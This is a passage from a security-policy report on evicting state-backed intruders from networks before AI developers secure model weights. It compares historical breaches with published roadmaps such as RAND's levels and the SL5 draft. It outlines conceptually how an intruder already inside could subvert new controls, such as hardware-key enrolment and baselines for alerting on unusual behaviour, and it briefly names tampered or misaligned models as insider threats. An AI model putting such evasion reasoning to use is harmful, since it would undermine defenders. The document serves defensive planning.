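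Nobody has established when and how the intruders first got in, partly because OPM could see so little of the traffic on its network. CyberScoop reports that the earliest known breach dates from November 2013, and that US-CERT traced some malware at OPM back to 2012. If so, a system image from early 2014 would not have been a safe reference copy. The House Oversight Committee judged that the 2014 and 2015 breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If X1 and X2 did work together, OPM spent two months studying only part of the operation.

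Krebs also reports a concern from a source in the US intelligence community that intruders who could copy clearance files for months might have changed them too, for example to grant clearances to people they had already recruited. Krebs had heard no good answer. An AI developer that keeps its vetting records on the old network would face the same doubt when choosing staff for an enclave.

### From hardening to the Shell

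After the March 2014 warning, OPM first planned to make major security improvements and keep its systems where they were. While doing that work, it decided that a complete move would be more effective. In June 2014 it hired a contractor, Imperatis, without competition, and according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Flash Audit Alert* (2015) the project had four phases:

1. Tactical: strengthen the security of the existing network.
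2. Shell: build a new environment in two commercial data centres.
3. Migration: move all of OPM's systems into it.
4. Cleanup: decommission the old hardware and systems.

The new environment, named after the Shell phase, would have no mainframes, and OPM said it would admit only applications that had been rebuilt to work with the new security features. The Shell resembled a clean-slate enclave in that old software could not simply move across. But it was meant to hold all of OPM's operations, including its data and the daily work of thousands of users, so OPM would have carried over far more from the old environment than it would have for an enclave of a few dozen people. X2 was also inside the old network for roughly the first ten months of the contract and could have read any plans OPM kept there.

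OPM estimated that the Tactical and Shell phases would cost about $93 million. The President's 2016 budget included $21 million of this, the Department of Homeland Security gave $5 million, and OPM was collecting the remaining $67 million from its own programme offices. OPM's entire cybersecurity spending in fiscal year 2015 was $7 million, according to the House committee's appendix.

The $93 million left out migration, which was likely to be the expensive part. OPM expected migration to take 18 to 24 months. The Inspector General pointed out that moving a single financial application off the mainframe had earlier taken OPM two years and more than $30 million, even though that project was relatively well managed. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Status Report on OPM's Responses to the Flash Audit Alert* (September 2015) put the number of applications to migrate at up to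 400. Most would have been smaller than the financial system, but ten migrations at that price would have cost more than $300 million.

### What the Inspector General objected to

The Inspector General agreed that OPM needed a modern environment and that the Tactical phase was an emergency that justified skipping some steps, but objected to treating the other phases as emergencies too. OPM had started building without a full inventory of its systems, so it could not know what the move would cost. It had not compared the Shell with alternatives and had no guaranteed money for migration. When auditors asked where that money would come from, officials said, in essence, that OPM would find it somehow.

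The auditors also opposed doing the whole project under a contract awarded without competition. OPM's director told Congress under oath that the agency had not yet awarded contracts for migration and cleanup. But the statement of work in the Imperatis contract covered both, and OPM later acknowledged that Imperatis would have a limited role in them.

OPM replied that preparing the formal business case would take eight months to a year and stall urgent work. The Inspector General answered that the time needed only showed how much planning OPM had skipped. OPM could have finished the Tactical phase, which was meant to deal with the immediate danger, while it planned the rest, so planning need not have left the old network undefended. Even so, hardening left problems behind. After declaring the Tactical phase complete, OPM had to shut down e-QIP, the system through which people submit their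 background information, for several weeks because of fundamental security flaws in its design.

The Inspector General's most useful warning for anyone building an enclave was that if migration stalled, OPM would have to support the old and new networks indefinitely with staff and money that were already insufficient for one, and both might become less secure.

Federal systems need a formal security review, called an authorisation, to operate. In April 2015, the same month it discovered X2, OPM extended the authorisations of all systems whose reviews had expired or were about to, because it expected to review everything again after the move. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges* (2017), auditors warned of "extreme risk" in neglecting the old systems.

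### How the Shell ended

In July 2015 the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected a request for $37 million to speed up migration. OPM submitted a business case that September, but officials admitted that its figures for modernising and migrating systems were "best guesses", according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Second Interim Status Report* (2016).

By May 2016 the Shell cost about $25 million a year to maintain. For 2017 to 2020, OPM budgeted only 20 to 25% of the project's IT money for modernising and moving applications, and the rest for keeping both environments secure and running. Auditors feared that maintenance would eventually take all of the project's IT money. OPM was also considering moving old systems unchanged into the new data centres and keeping them logically separate. That would have saved money in the short term but left OPM with two environments to defend.

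The government had meanwhile decided to make the Department of Defense responsible for the IT behind background investigations. This removed some of OPM's most sensitive systems from the project, along with much of the revenue OPM had planned to spend on it.

OPM terminated the Imperatis contract on 9 May 2016, Federal News Network reported, and the company went out of business. OPM had paid it more than $45 million. The agency then abandoned the project and closed both new data centres, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018). It salvaged many of the security tools it had bought for the Shell by installing them in the old network.

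OPM's experience doesn't show whether a new environment would have kept X2 out, because the Shell never held anything that X2 wanted. OPM failed because it tried to migrate the whole agency. Microsoft's pristine environment takes only critical assets, which avoids most of that migration, but it leaves the organisation with two environments permanently. A developer that builds an enclave therefore also needs a budget for defending the old network for as long as anybody uses it.

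### Hardening after the Shell

OPM was left with its original approach. In June 2016 it told the House committee that it had introduced two-factor authentication for all users, restricted remote access to users on government-owned computers, and installed software that stops sensitive data such as social security numbers from leaving its network without authorisation.

Auditors found that OPM had improved its security but left much undone. OPM claimed in 2017 that 53% of its major applications used multi-factor authentication, but its Office of the Inspector General found only two that required a smart card at the application itself. The others relied on the card check at the entrance to the network, so an intruder already inside, such as one using a stolen contractor account, could open them with a password. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found one high-value system on which OPM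 had not encrypted stored data and another on which it did not encrypt data in transit. FedSmith (2018) reported that OPM had completed 11 of 19 US-CERT recommendations.

Turnover contributed to the difficulty. Six people served as chief information officer between June 2015 and February 2018, and the Inspector General wrote that none had stayed long enough to establish a strategy.

### Two government networks cleaned in place

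While X2 was copying OPM's files, the US State Department was fighting hackers in its unclassified email system. It shut the system down over a weekend in November 2014 to improve security. In February 2015, three months after the department had confirmed the breach, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers were still there. Each time the defenders found one of the hackers' tools, the hackers changed it slightly to avoid detection. US officials linked the hackers to Russia.

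Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, later described a 24-hour fight of this kind as "hand-to-hand combat". The Washington Post identified the network as the State Department's. When defenders cut the connection between the hackers and their malware, the hackers set up another. The defenders also had help that few companies could expect, because Dutch intelligence had broken into the hackers' own network and was passing on what it saw, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018.

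The German parliament, the Bundestag, did more of the work at once. Hackers entered its network in spring 2015, gained administrator rights and stole a large amount of data, including emails. They kept some access for weeks after they were discovered. About three months after the discovery, the parliament took the network offline for about four days from 20 August, during the summer recess, and rebuilt central parts of the system. It kept most of its hardware, although early press reports had suggested it might have to replace all its computers. The shutdown was within the three to five days that CISA later told SolarWinds victims to expect.

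Germany and the European Union blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2017 Germany's cybersecurity agency investigated suspicious traffic from the parliament's network and said it found no new infection. That is some evidence that the rebuild worked, although the finding concerns a later attempted intrusion and the agency had helped with the clean-up.

### Google's new access rules

Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network the previous month and stolen intellectual property. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Google's long-term response, called BeyondCorp, was an early large-scale example of zero trust.

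Google keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and gives each one a certificate. A gateway in front of the internal services checks the certificate and the user's identity.

Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described the design in a 2014 article. To avoid disrupting people's work, Google recorded their normal network traffic, tested it against the new rules, and moved them across once nearly everything would still work. The change took several years and needed no general shutdown.

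BeyondCorp removed the privileges that came with being inside Google's network, which the Aurora hackers had relied on. Google had to remove the hackers separately, and has said little publicly about how it did so or how it checked. The best public result concerns a related measure, physical security keys. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. That record does not cover access that hackers gained before then.

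### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

Telecom companies have had to clean networks that they cannot switch off. By the end of December 2024, the White House had counted nine US telecom companies breached by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. Early that month, Jeff Greene of CISA said nobody could predict when the companies would fully evict the hackers.

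A few weeks later AT&T said it detected no activity by state hackers in its networks "at this time", and Verizon said it had contained the incident. Neither statement was a claim that the hackers had been evicted. In mid-2025 Brett Leatherman, who led the FBI's cyber division, called the hackers largely contained and dormant in the telecom networks, which means they could still have had a foothold.

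In a joint advisory in August 2025, US agencies and partners in a dozen other countries explained that these intruders are hard to remove because they alter router settings to keep access for long periods and move between companies through trusted connections. The agencies repeated CISA's SolarWinds advice to map the whole intrusion before removing it all at once. AI developers also have a lot of network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor. However, a training cluster is easier to take offline than a national telephone network, because interrupting a training run costs the developer money but does not cut off the public's phone service.

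### Comparing the cases

| Case | Path | Time taken | Did the intruder remain or return? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM eviction, 2014 | Cleaned in place | Two months of watching, then the Big Bang | X2 remained for another 323 days | House Oversight Committee |
| OPM Shell, 2014 to 2016 | New environment for everything | About two years; abandoned | Never tested | OPM Office of the Inspector General |
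| State Department, 2014 to 2015 | Cleaned in place, with shutdowns | More than three months | Remained after the first shutdown | Press reports citing officials; Ledgett |
| Bundestag, 2015 | Cleaned in place, with a partial rebuild | About three months, four days of it offline | No sign of it in the 2017 investigation | Germany's cybersecurity agency |
| Google, from 2010 | Changed access rules in place | Several years, no general shutdown | No public evidence that the intruder stayed | Google |
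| Telecom companies, from 2024 | Cleaned in place while operating | Most of a year or longer | "Contained", by mid-2025 | The companies and the FBI |

None of these organisations finished building a separate environment for its most valuable assets after an intrusion. The table therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how cleaning in place goes wrong, but almost none about how often an enclave built from scratch succeeds. The closest finished historical example is the second American embassy building in Moscow, which took far longer and protected conversations rather than computers.

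The last column matters as much as the one before it. "Evicted" is usually the victim's own claim, and a victim has reasons to believe it and to want customers and legislators to believe it. On 27 May 2014, OPM was sincerely confident that its eviction had worked. The mistake came to light only because OPM eventually found X2, and a more careful intruder might have stayed hidden. A failed eviction looks successful if the intruder is never found, so public cases understate how often evictions fail.

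Successful evictions are also missing from the record, which biases it in the opposite direction. A company that removes an intruder before anything important leaves usually has no reason to publish the story, and its lawyers may have reasons not to. The OPM breach, by contrast, became a scandal because millions of people's records were stolen, and Congress spent a year investigating. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so no one can calculate a failure rate from a handful of cases like these.

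Even the OPM record has gaps. The House committee had to issue a subpoena to get some documents, and during the investigation OPM returned a contractor's forensic device with all its data deleted. The report was also written by one party's staff, and the committee's Democrats published a rebuttal that blamed contractors for more of what went wrong. The dates of the Big Bang and of X2's discovery are better established than the committee's judgements about what would have prevented the thefts.

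The comparison also lacks a control group. If the State Department had disconnected for five days in November 2014, or if OPM had waited another month before the Big Bang, the results might have been better or worse. In December 2014 the State Department's attackers were resisting in real time while OPM's were working unnoticed, so differences between the outcomes may reflect the intruders as much as the defenders' methods.

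AI developers also differ from these victims, so some lessons carry over better than others. A young, well-funded company has no close equivalent to OPM's mainframes, scattered budgets and six chief information officers, so the Shell's collapse is weak evidence that such a company would fail to build an enclave. The intrusion is much more relevant, because X2 needed one contractor's credentials and a backdoor that nobody was looking for, and AI developers have contractors too.

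## Do staged security roadmaps assume that the lab starts uncompromised?

For most of the year after its Big Bang, OPM was adding security tools to a network that Hacker X2 was still inside. An AI developer could do the same while following a published plan for protecting model weights. Many such plans are staged roadmaps, which move an organisation up through levels of security, each built on the one before. A roadmap has a clean-start assumption if it works only when no intruder is present at the beginning and its authors don't mention this. The argument that roadmaps have this flaw goes as follows:

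1. A staged roadmap adds controls to an environment that already exists.
2. Many of those controls work only if the accounts, devices, software and staff were sound when the developer switched the controls on.
3. No step in the roadmap establishes that they were sound.
4. So a developer can complete every step of a level while an intruder remains inside.

Suppose an intruder controls a researcher's office account when the developer moves up a security level by requiring a hardware key for every login. Staff register their keys by logging in one last time with their old passwords. The intruder logs in as the researcher, registers a second key, and can then pass the new check. An auditor would correctly report that every login needs a hardware key, even though the intruder still has access.

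The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true, but how true they are varies from one plan to another.

### Intruders build up while a developer climbs

RAND's scale is cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3. RAND generally advises a developer to mature at one level before investing in the next, unless the developer expects to need high security soon. Maturing first is sensible because shielded rooms are a waste of money if an attacker can guess a password. But a developer that does so spends years at levels that cannot keep a state out.

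RAND's experts scored 38 kinds of attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation in each attacker category was to succeed. For most of these attacks, the imagined victim was an average technology company with only widely available security. That is roughly SL1, the lowest security level, where a young AI developer would probably start, so the scores give some idea of its exposure. RAND adds that if many operations try the same attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score implies.

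Suppose the yearly chance that a state gets into a developer's network is 20% at SL2, 10% at SL3 and 3% at SL4, and that the developer spends two years at each level.

| Period | Chance of a break-in each year | Chance that a state has got in by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two years at SL2 | 20% | 36% |
| Two years at SL3 | 10% | 48% |
| Two years at SL4 | 3% | 51% |

These rates are invented and the last column ignores evictions, but almost all of the risk that a state is inside the SL4 network comes from the years before the developer reached SL4. Moving to SL4 made new break-ins much rarer, but it did not reduce the 48% chance that a state was already inside unless the new controls also removed existing intruders. If they removed half of them, the chance of an intruder on the day the developer reached SL4 would be about 24%.

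The exception for short timelines helps a little, because a developer that hurries spends less time at the lower security levels. But it also has less time to search for anyone who got in while it was at those levels.

### Which controls need a clean start

Whether a new control removes an old intruder depends on what the control relies on when the developer first switches it on.

| Control | What has to be sound at the start | Effect on an intruder already inside |
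|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for login | Each account, when its owner registers a key | The intruder can register a key too |
| Approved list of signed programs | The signing keys, and every program on the first list | A malicious program can get a valid signature |
| Alerts for unusual behaviour | The records that define usual behaviour | The intruder's habits look usual |
| Two-person approval | The approval system, and most of the approvers | Two accounts under the intruder's control can approve each other |
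| Firmware measurement at start-up | The security chip and the list of expected measurements | A list made from an altered machine accepts the alteration |
| Accelerators that block their host computer | The accelerator and its maker's signing key | The intruder can control the host and still not read the weights |
| Output cap in hardware | The device that limits the traffic | The intruder is limited like everyone else |
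| Replacement of every password and key | The login system | Stolen passwords stop working, including those nobody knew about |
| Attack exercises that start with an insider's access | The testers | The exercise shows what an intruder could reach but doesn't find one |

Every control in the table depends on something being uncompromised, but some depend on much more than others. Hardware keys depend on a thousand accounts being uncompromised on the day staff register them, while an output cap depends on one device on a cable, which engineers can take apart and inspect. Accelerators are somewhere between the two, because a developer has thousands of them and can't easily see inside them.

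How the developer introduces a control can matter as much as which control it is. If a security officer hands each key to its owner and registers it in person, the registration doesn't depend on who controls the owner's old account. Firmware measurement is much more reliable if the expected values come from the manufacturer and not from machines already in the cluster. A roadmap could depend much less on a clean start if it specified where each control's initial keys or reference values come from.

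### The search that RAND requires

RAND's scale, the best known, has steps that check for an existing intruder. Its SL3 benchmark includes frequent compromise assessments and checks of software against gold images.

RAND's method also covers attacks after the first break-in. It counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if getting them takes further attacks, and its 38 attacks include expanding existing access. RAND then assigns each measure to the lowest level at which some attacker could carry out the attack it prevents. A developer that follows the benchmarks is therefore also defending against attackers who already have some access.

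However, the search has three weaknesses. First, it begins at SL3, so a developer that follows the staging advice could spend years at SL1 and SL2 before it has to look for intruders. Second, a developer meets this recurring requirement even if it searches and finds nothing, but in the earlier example a clean result only halved the chance of an intruder. Third, a gold image made after the break-in would hide what the search is looking for.

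RAND also treats plans for limiting the harm after weights are stolen as important but outside the scope of its study, which is about preventing the theft.

A developer could fix the timing by searching for an existing compromise before each move up the scale and making its reference copies only after the search. This would cost little compared with the controls the developer is about to buy, and finding a compromise would change which controls it should buy.

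### What the SL5 draft checks on the way in

The Institute for Security and Technology describes the SL5 Task Force's work as a "technical roadmap and standard". The threat model in the version 0.1 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes state attackers with "access developed over decades", so the draft is unlikely to assume that every developer's network is clean. Some of its controls are meant to work with an intruder present, such as accelerators that shut out a compromised host computer.

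The draft also includes checks on most things that enter an enclave, including staff, code, hardware and outside data. The vetting would cover long-time employees. Engineers would repeat the hardware inspections periodically and test a sample of the accelerators to confirm, for instance, that the host can't read protected memory. The developer would record which version of the screening software examined each piece of data, so that it can screen old data again when the software improves. This rescreening is a search for something that got in earlier, but it covers only data.

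The SL5 draft describes new buildings, a new network and new chips, so the claim that roadmaps just add controls to an existing environment is mostly false for it. Its gaps are narrower than that claim suggests.

The checks depend on the people and machines that carry them out. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify where the first signing keys, the first administrators' accounts or the screening software should come from. A developer could bring all three from its office network and still satisfy the written controls. Their draft also allows provisional access during vetting, with compensating controls defined in a separate document. An agent already on the staff might get access before the investigators finish.

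The word "external" is also ambiguous. The draft requires screening for all external data, which could mean data from outside the SL5 Network or only data from outside the company. Only the first reading would require screening the company's own files when they arrive from the old network. The draft describes the SL5 Network as cut off from external networks, which suggests the first reading, but a developer in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the second.

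The draft also leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions, even though Thiergart and colleagues count a compromised or misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. A model that an intruder tampered with on the old network would be this kind of threat.

The draft lists 17 open questions, three in its main text and 14 in an appendix. None of them is about a developer that already has an intruder.

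Searching a network for an existing compromise takes months, not years, so its absence from version 0.1's list of slow measures is only weak evidence that the draft assumes the lab starts uncompromised. The complete standard will build on the controls for the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 and other government baselines.

However, part of a clean start has to happen early, because if an intruder reads a server order, a search two years later won't undo the leak. Separate purchasing and separate administrators belong at the beginning of the schedule, which is what version 0.1 is for.

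The Task Force's plan for a quick switch to SL5 makes this more pressing, because Thiergart and colleagues don't specify what happens in the new facility before the switch. A developer that has paid for thousands of chips will want to use them, probably with ordinary accounts and a connection to the office network. If it does, the facility will no longer be a clean start when the switch happens. The developer would have to keep the equipment idle, run it in isolation from the first day, or replace every account and recheck all the firmware during the switch.

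### Three broader plans

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST published in July 2026, treats existing compromise as a serious concern in places. It lists altered firmware among the most significant threats. Its main example is the baseboard management controller, the small processor through which administrators manage a server remotely. An intruder who controls it can change the start-up settings and install firmware that remains after the disk is replaced.

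They recommend zero trust, which they describe as assuming that breaches are inevitable. They also recommend a hardware root of trust, a security chip that verifies software before it runs. They call this chip "inherently trusted", which is reasonable if it arrived unaltered, but their draft can't establish that because it leaves supply chains and personnel to a separate project. They also write that zero trust stops an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised, but this would not hold if that component were the identity system.

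Guo and Tomlinson recommend constant monitoring, but they don't recommend an initial search for an intruder. They also want operators to design security into a data centre from the start. The draft doesn't discuss how a developer with a five-year-old cluster could make up for having missed that stage.

The executive summary of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why a search for compromise may be hardest in the training cluster, where it matters most. Standards for ordinary data centres concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, but most traffic in a training cluster is between accelerators. Ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle the speed of that traffic, and the network that carries it has no points where a defender could inspect it. Stopping a training run to investigate also wastes expensive computing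 time. A compromise assessment that covers the office network thoroughly might therefore reveal little about the cluster.

The foundation's recommendations start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and add what AI needs, so they are additive in the argument's sense. But they also tell operators to plan for intruders who go undetected for a long time, and to write response plans for stolen weights, sabotaged training and altered checkpoints (the copies of a model that a developer saves during training). Developers restart from checkpoints after a failure, so restoring one that an intruder had altered would bring the alteration back.

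*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, sets out a programme for the US government. Nevo directly addresses the risk of existing compromise in one case, the AI systems that companies increasingly use for cyber defence. He argues that companies must first establish confidence that these systems have not been compromised, because otherwise relying on them will make the companies' software more vulnerable.

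His programme has several parts that would help a developer deal with an intruder. Government experts would give developers techniques for auditing the software they already use, in source and executable form. Every quarter, teams led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials, and developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would collect and share information on state threats to AI systems. Of these, only the intelligence programme seems likely to identify a particular intruder who is hiding well. Audits and exercises find bad code and weak defences, but intelligence agencies could learn from a foreign service's records which employee it recruited. Dutch intelligence gave the State Department's defenders this kind of help.

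### What each plan includes

The table records what each plan contains on four points. "None" means the plan does not address the point, though its writers may have considered it and left it to someone else.

| Plan | Mentions existing compromise | Requires a search | Requires new roots of trust | What to do on finding an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Yes, as access that some attackers already have | Yes, from SL3 | Partly: an isolated network and vetted equipment at SL5 | Harm after a theft is out of scope |
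| SL5 draft (2026) | Yes, in the threat model | Only for data already admitted | Partly: new chips and buildings; none for accounts or signing keys | Quarantine for data; suspended access for risky staff |
| NIST draft (2026) | Yes, through zero trust and firmware threats | Continuous monitoring; no initial search | Recommends a hardware root of trust and takes it as sound | None |
| Nevo (2025) | Yes, for AI used in cyber defence | Software audits and attack exercises | Partly: new government-owned facilities and approved suppliers | Quick repair of weaknesses that exercises find |
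| Foundation for American Innovation (2026), summary | Yes, through long dwell times | Monitoring where possible | Vetting of firmware suppliers | Response plans for theft, poisoning and sabotage |

All five plans mention existing compromise in some form, so none simply assumes that developers start uncompromised. They are weakest in the last column, because none explains how finding an intruder affects a developer's progress, for example whether a developer at SL4 still counts as SL4 after discovering an intruder who has been present for two years.

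### Levels as descriptions of an end state

A defender of the levels would answer that this question is confused. RAND defines each level by the attacks a system can withstand, and only then lists measures that should be enough to reach it. If a state intruder in the network can copy the weights, the developer isn't at SL4, however many of the listed measures it has taken. On this view, each level sets a goal and the developer chooses how to meet it. RAND expects developers to adapt the list to their own threats.

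The reply is right about the definitions, and it implies that a developer must deal with old compromises before claiming SL5, the top level. SL5 concerns operations that draw on access built up over decades, so a developer that has never checked for such access can't plausibly claim to withstand them.

In practice, though, people use the levels to rate real companies, as in the reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reviewers can inspect measures more easily than outcomes. RAND also advises on how to reach the levels in stages, so the defence that it describes only an end state doesn't fully hold.

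A weaker form of the original argument therefore holds. A developer can have every measure on a level's list in place and still have an intruder, so completing the list doesn't prove that the developer has reached that level. RAND's scale doesn't require readers to treat the list as proof, but it does little to prevent them from doing so.

### Company commitments triggered by capability

AI companies publish their own frameworks, which RAND describes as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meeting. Security rises as models become more dangerous. This is a reasonable way to spend money, but it creates a timing problem for a company that may already have an intruder.

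Suppose a company trains a model on its ordinary network, finds in testing that it has passed the threshold for a higher security level, and tightens its security within a month. By then, the finished weights have been on the old network throughout testing, and partly trained versions have been there for longer. An intruder already on the network would have had all that time to copy them, so the tighter security might come too late, even though it would protect the model from new intruders. To avoid this, the company would have to predict the model's capabilities and raise its security before training begins.

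Nevo's proposal has the same difficulty, because he suggests small pilot facilities that could serve as emergency shelters for models that developers discover after training to be critical.

Nevo also criticised what two companies had promised as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents, so his criticism applies to the versions he read. The clean-start argument has little bearing on a promise of SL2, which was never meant to keep a state out, but it becomes relevant when a company promises SL4 or higher.

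Companies may also have weak incentives to look for an old intruder. Nevo points out that a backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in wartime would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. One can extend his reasoning to searches, because the company pays for the search and is embarrassed if it finds something, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Companies may therefore need an outside requirement to make them search early and report honestly.

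### Adding a starting condition

Outside bodies are now drafting security requirements. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 Task Force's draft, and a security framework for AI data centres from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Guo and Tomlinson's draft was open for comments until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. If the drafts continue to omit prior compromise, a contractor could meet the eventual requirements without looking for an intruder.

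For each control that needs a clean start, a short starting condition could require the developer to record where the starting point came from, such as the machine that made the signing key or the period that the monitoring software learned from. The developer would search for intruders before counting the control as working. If it later found one, it would stop claiming the security level until it had identified and replaced every starting point the intruder could have reached.

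The record would be useful even if the search missed an intruder. When OPM found X2 in 2015, investigators could not establish how or when the intruders first got in. If a developer later learned when a break-in happened, a dated list of its signing keys, reference images and administrator accounts would at least let it tell which of them existed before that date.

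## Which path should a lab take, given the time and cost of each?

A developer that has recorded where its keys and reference copies came from still has to decide where to train its next model. A new enclave looks more secure, because it replaces most of the roots of trust that an intruder may control. But it takes time to build, and the developer's models stay on the old network until it opens.

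### How long an enclave takes

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They say developers can't retrofit the measures in their first draft on short notice. RAND's 2024 study points to a similar date. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, drawing on an interview with Nevo and his colleague Dan Lahav, reports that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, which would mean 2029.

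The SL5 Task Force also gives a much shorter goal for how long a prepared developer would need to switch SL5 on. It is six months in the draft standard, three to six months on the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group, and one to three months in the institute's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. There is no public record of any developer making the switch. These periods start once preparation is finished, so a developer that hasn't prepared has to add years.

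Chips take the longest. Manufacturers have to design security features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to write these features into purchase contracts while the chip is still being designed, and warn that nobody can influence a manufacturer's plans retroactively. A small developer may have little influence at any stage.

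A standard US government background check can also take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). It cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and suggests that investigators might never complete checks on many of them. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that US clearance processes are too slow for the industry, and that the US should welcome anyone who wants to help and can pass some new kind of check. Nobody has shown that a faster check would catch a well-prepared agent.

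The dates above are for SL5, but a clean-slate enclave doesn't have to reach SL5. A developer could take one hall of a data centre it is already building, fill it with new, ordinary commercial servers, give 50 vetted people new accounts, and cap the output over its cable. The chips, and probably the shielding, would fall short of the draft standard, but the enclave would share no trust with the old network. No public source estimates how long this would take. A year seems possible for a company that already has a building and chips on order, though that is a guess.

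### When the most valuable models may arrive

The SL5 draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may be only a year or two from building its own next generation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated in October 2026, calls it plausible that the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

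| Date | What the source expects or aims for |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Earliest plausible date for automating the work of top research teams, according to Anthropic |
| July 2027 | Anthropic's target for finishing most of a long list of security improvements to its existing systems |
| 2028 | OpenAI's expected date for automated researchers, as cited by Thiergart and colleagues |
| 2028 or 2029 | Option of SL5, the aim of Thiergart and colleagues |
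| 2029 | End of the five years in RAND's estimate |

Based on the dates in the table, the models would arrive before the facilities are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology also concludes that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist when AI research becomes automated.

A developer planning its security has to take the early dates seriously, because a theft in 2027 can't be undone later. Still, the forecasts may be too early. They come from companies that sell the models and from a group that campaigns for better security, and "as soon as" describes an early possibility, not a central estimate. If the models arrive in 2032, a developer that starts building now has plenty of time.

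An enclave finished too late to protect the first highly valuable model can still protect the next one, which will probably be worth more. Any weights stolen from the first model lose value when the next one arrives.

### What each path costs

The largest published price is for a government programme that Nevo proposed for IFP, the Institute for Progress. US agencies would spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, test them in small pilot facilities, and then build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo also wants officials to study whether existing government and commercial buildings could be retrofitted, which might save a good deal of time.

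The extra cost of an enclave would depend on what the developer already planned to buy. Anthropic says it is building its own data centres, and in October it added goals for their physical security. A company in that position would have bought the chips anyway, so the extra cost is the shielding, the guards, the separate purchasing and the time that chips sit idle. It is therefore cheapest to build an enclave while planning the next cluster, before office accounts have had access to it.

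The effect on research speed is harder to estimate. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments typical of US government programmes would have a prohibitive effect on productivity, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave to work for a startup. Nevo replied in the same article that SL5 wouldn't require putting a whole company in a sealed room, since most work at an AI developer doesn't require reading the full weights of its best model.

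Part of this disagreement is about what the enclave protects. Nevo was talking about weights, which few people need to access. The SL5 draft also covers research and software, and puts every terminal on its network in a Red Zone. A developer that wanted to protect its methods to the same level would have to bring far more than 50 people into the enclave, and Thiergart's worry would apply to most of its researchers.

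Training across several sites would be disrupted most. Suppose an ordinary run combines the work of all its chips every ten seconds. If couriers carried the updates between buildings once a day, as the SL5 draft speculates, each site would take 8,640 steps before it received updates from the others. Some kinds of training might tolerate that. For the rest, a developer would need one building large enough for the whole run, which would limit the choice of site and add to the delay.

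Anthropic has tried to measure how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated networks. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale simulation of the company's main workflows on such networks, with a few limited remote connections. By October 2026 Anthropic had run workloads in prototype environments, but it had put little effort into the physical security that would go with them. It has published no figure for the productivity loss.

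Hardening costs less and starts sooner, but it is still expensive. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort Anthropic began in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for three months, that was about 38 person-years of work. An enclave that slowed 50 researchers by a quarter would take up 12.5 person-years every year. That is a modest amount of time, but it would come from the people working on the company's most valuable model.

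### A two-year calculation

The protection a developer gets for its time and money depends on quantities that nobody knows, but a small model with invented numbers can show how they interact. The model calculates the chance that, at some point in the next two years, an intruder is in whichever network holds the developer's valuable weights. It assumes that any such intruder steals the weights, so its results are upper bounds on the chance of theft for the inputs chosen.

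| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that an intruder is in the old network now | 50% |
| Chance that an eviction removes an intruder who is there | 60% |
| Chance that an old compromise passes into the enclave (carry-over) | 15% |
| Rate of new break-ins to the old network, hardened or not | 0.10 a year |
| Rate of new break-ins to the enclave | 0.03 a year |

If new break-ins occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−rt). The old network therefore has an 81.9% chance of going two years without one.

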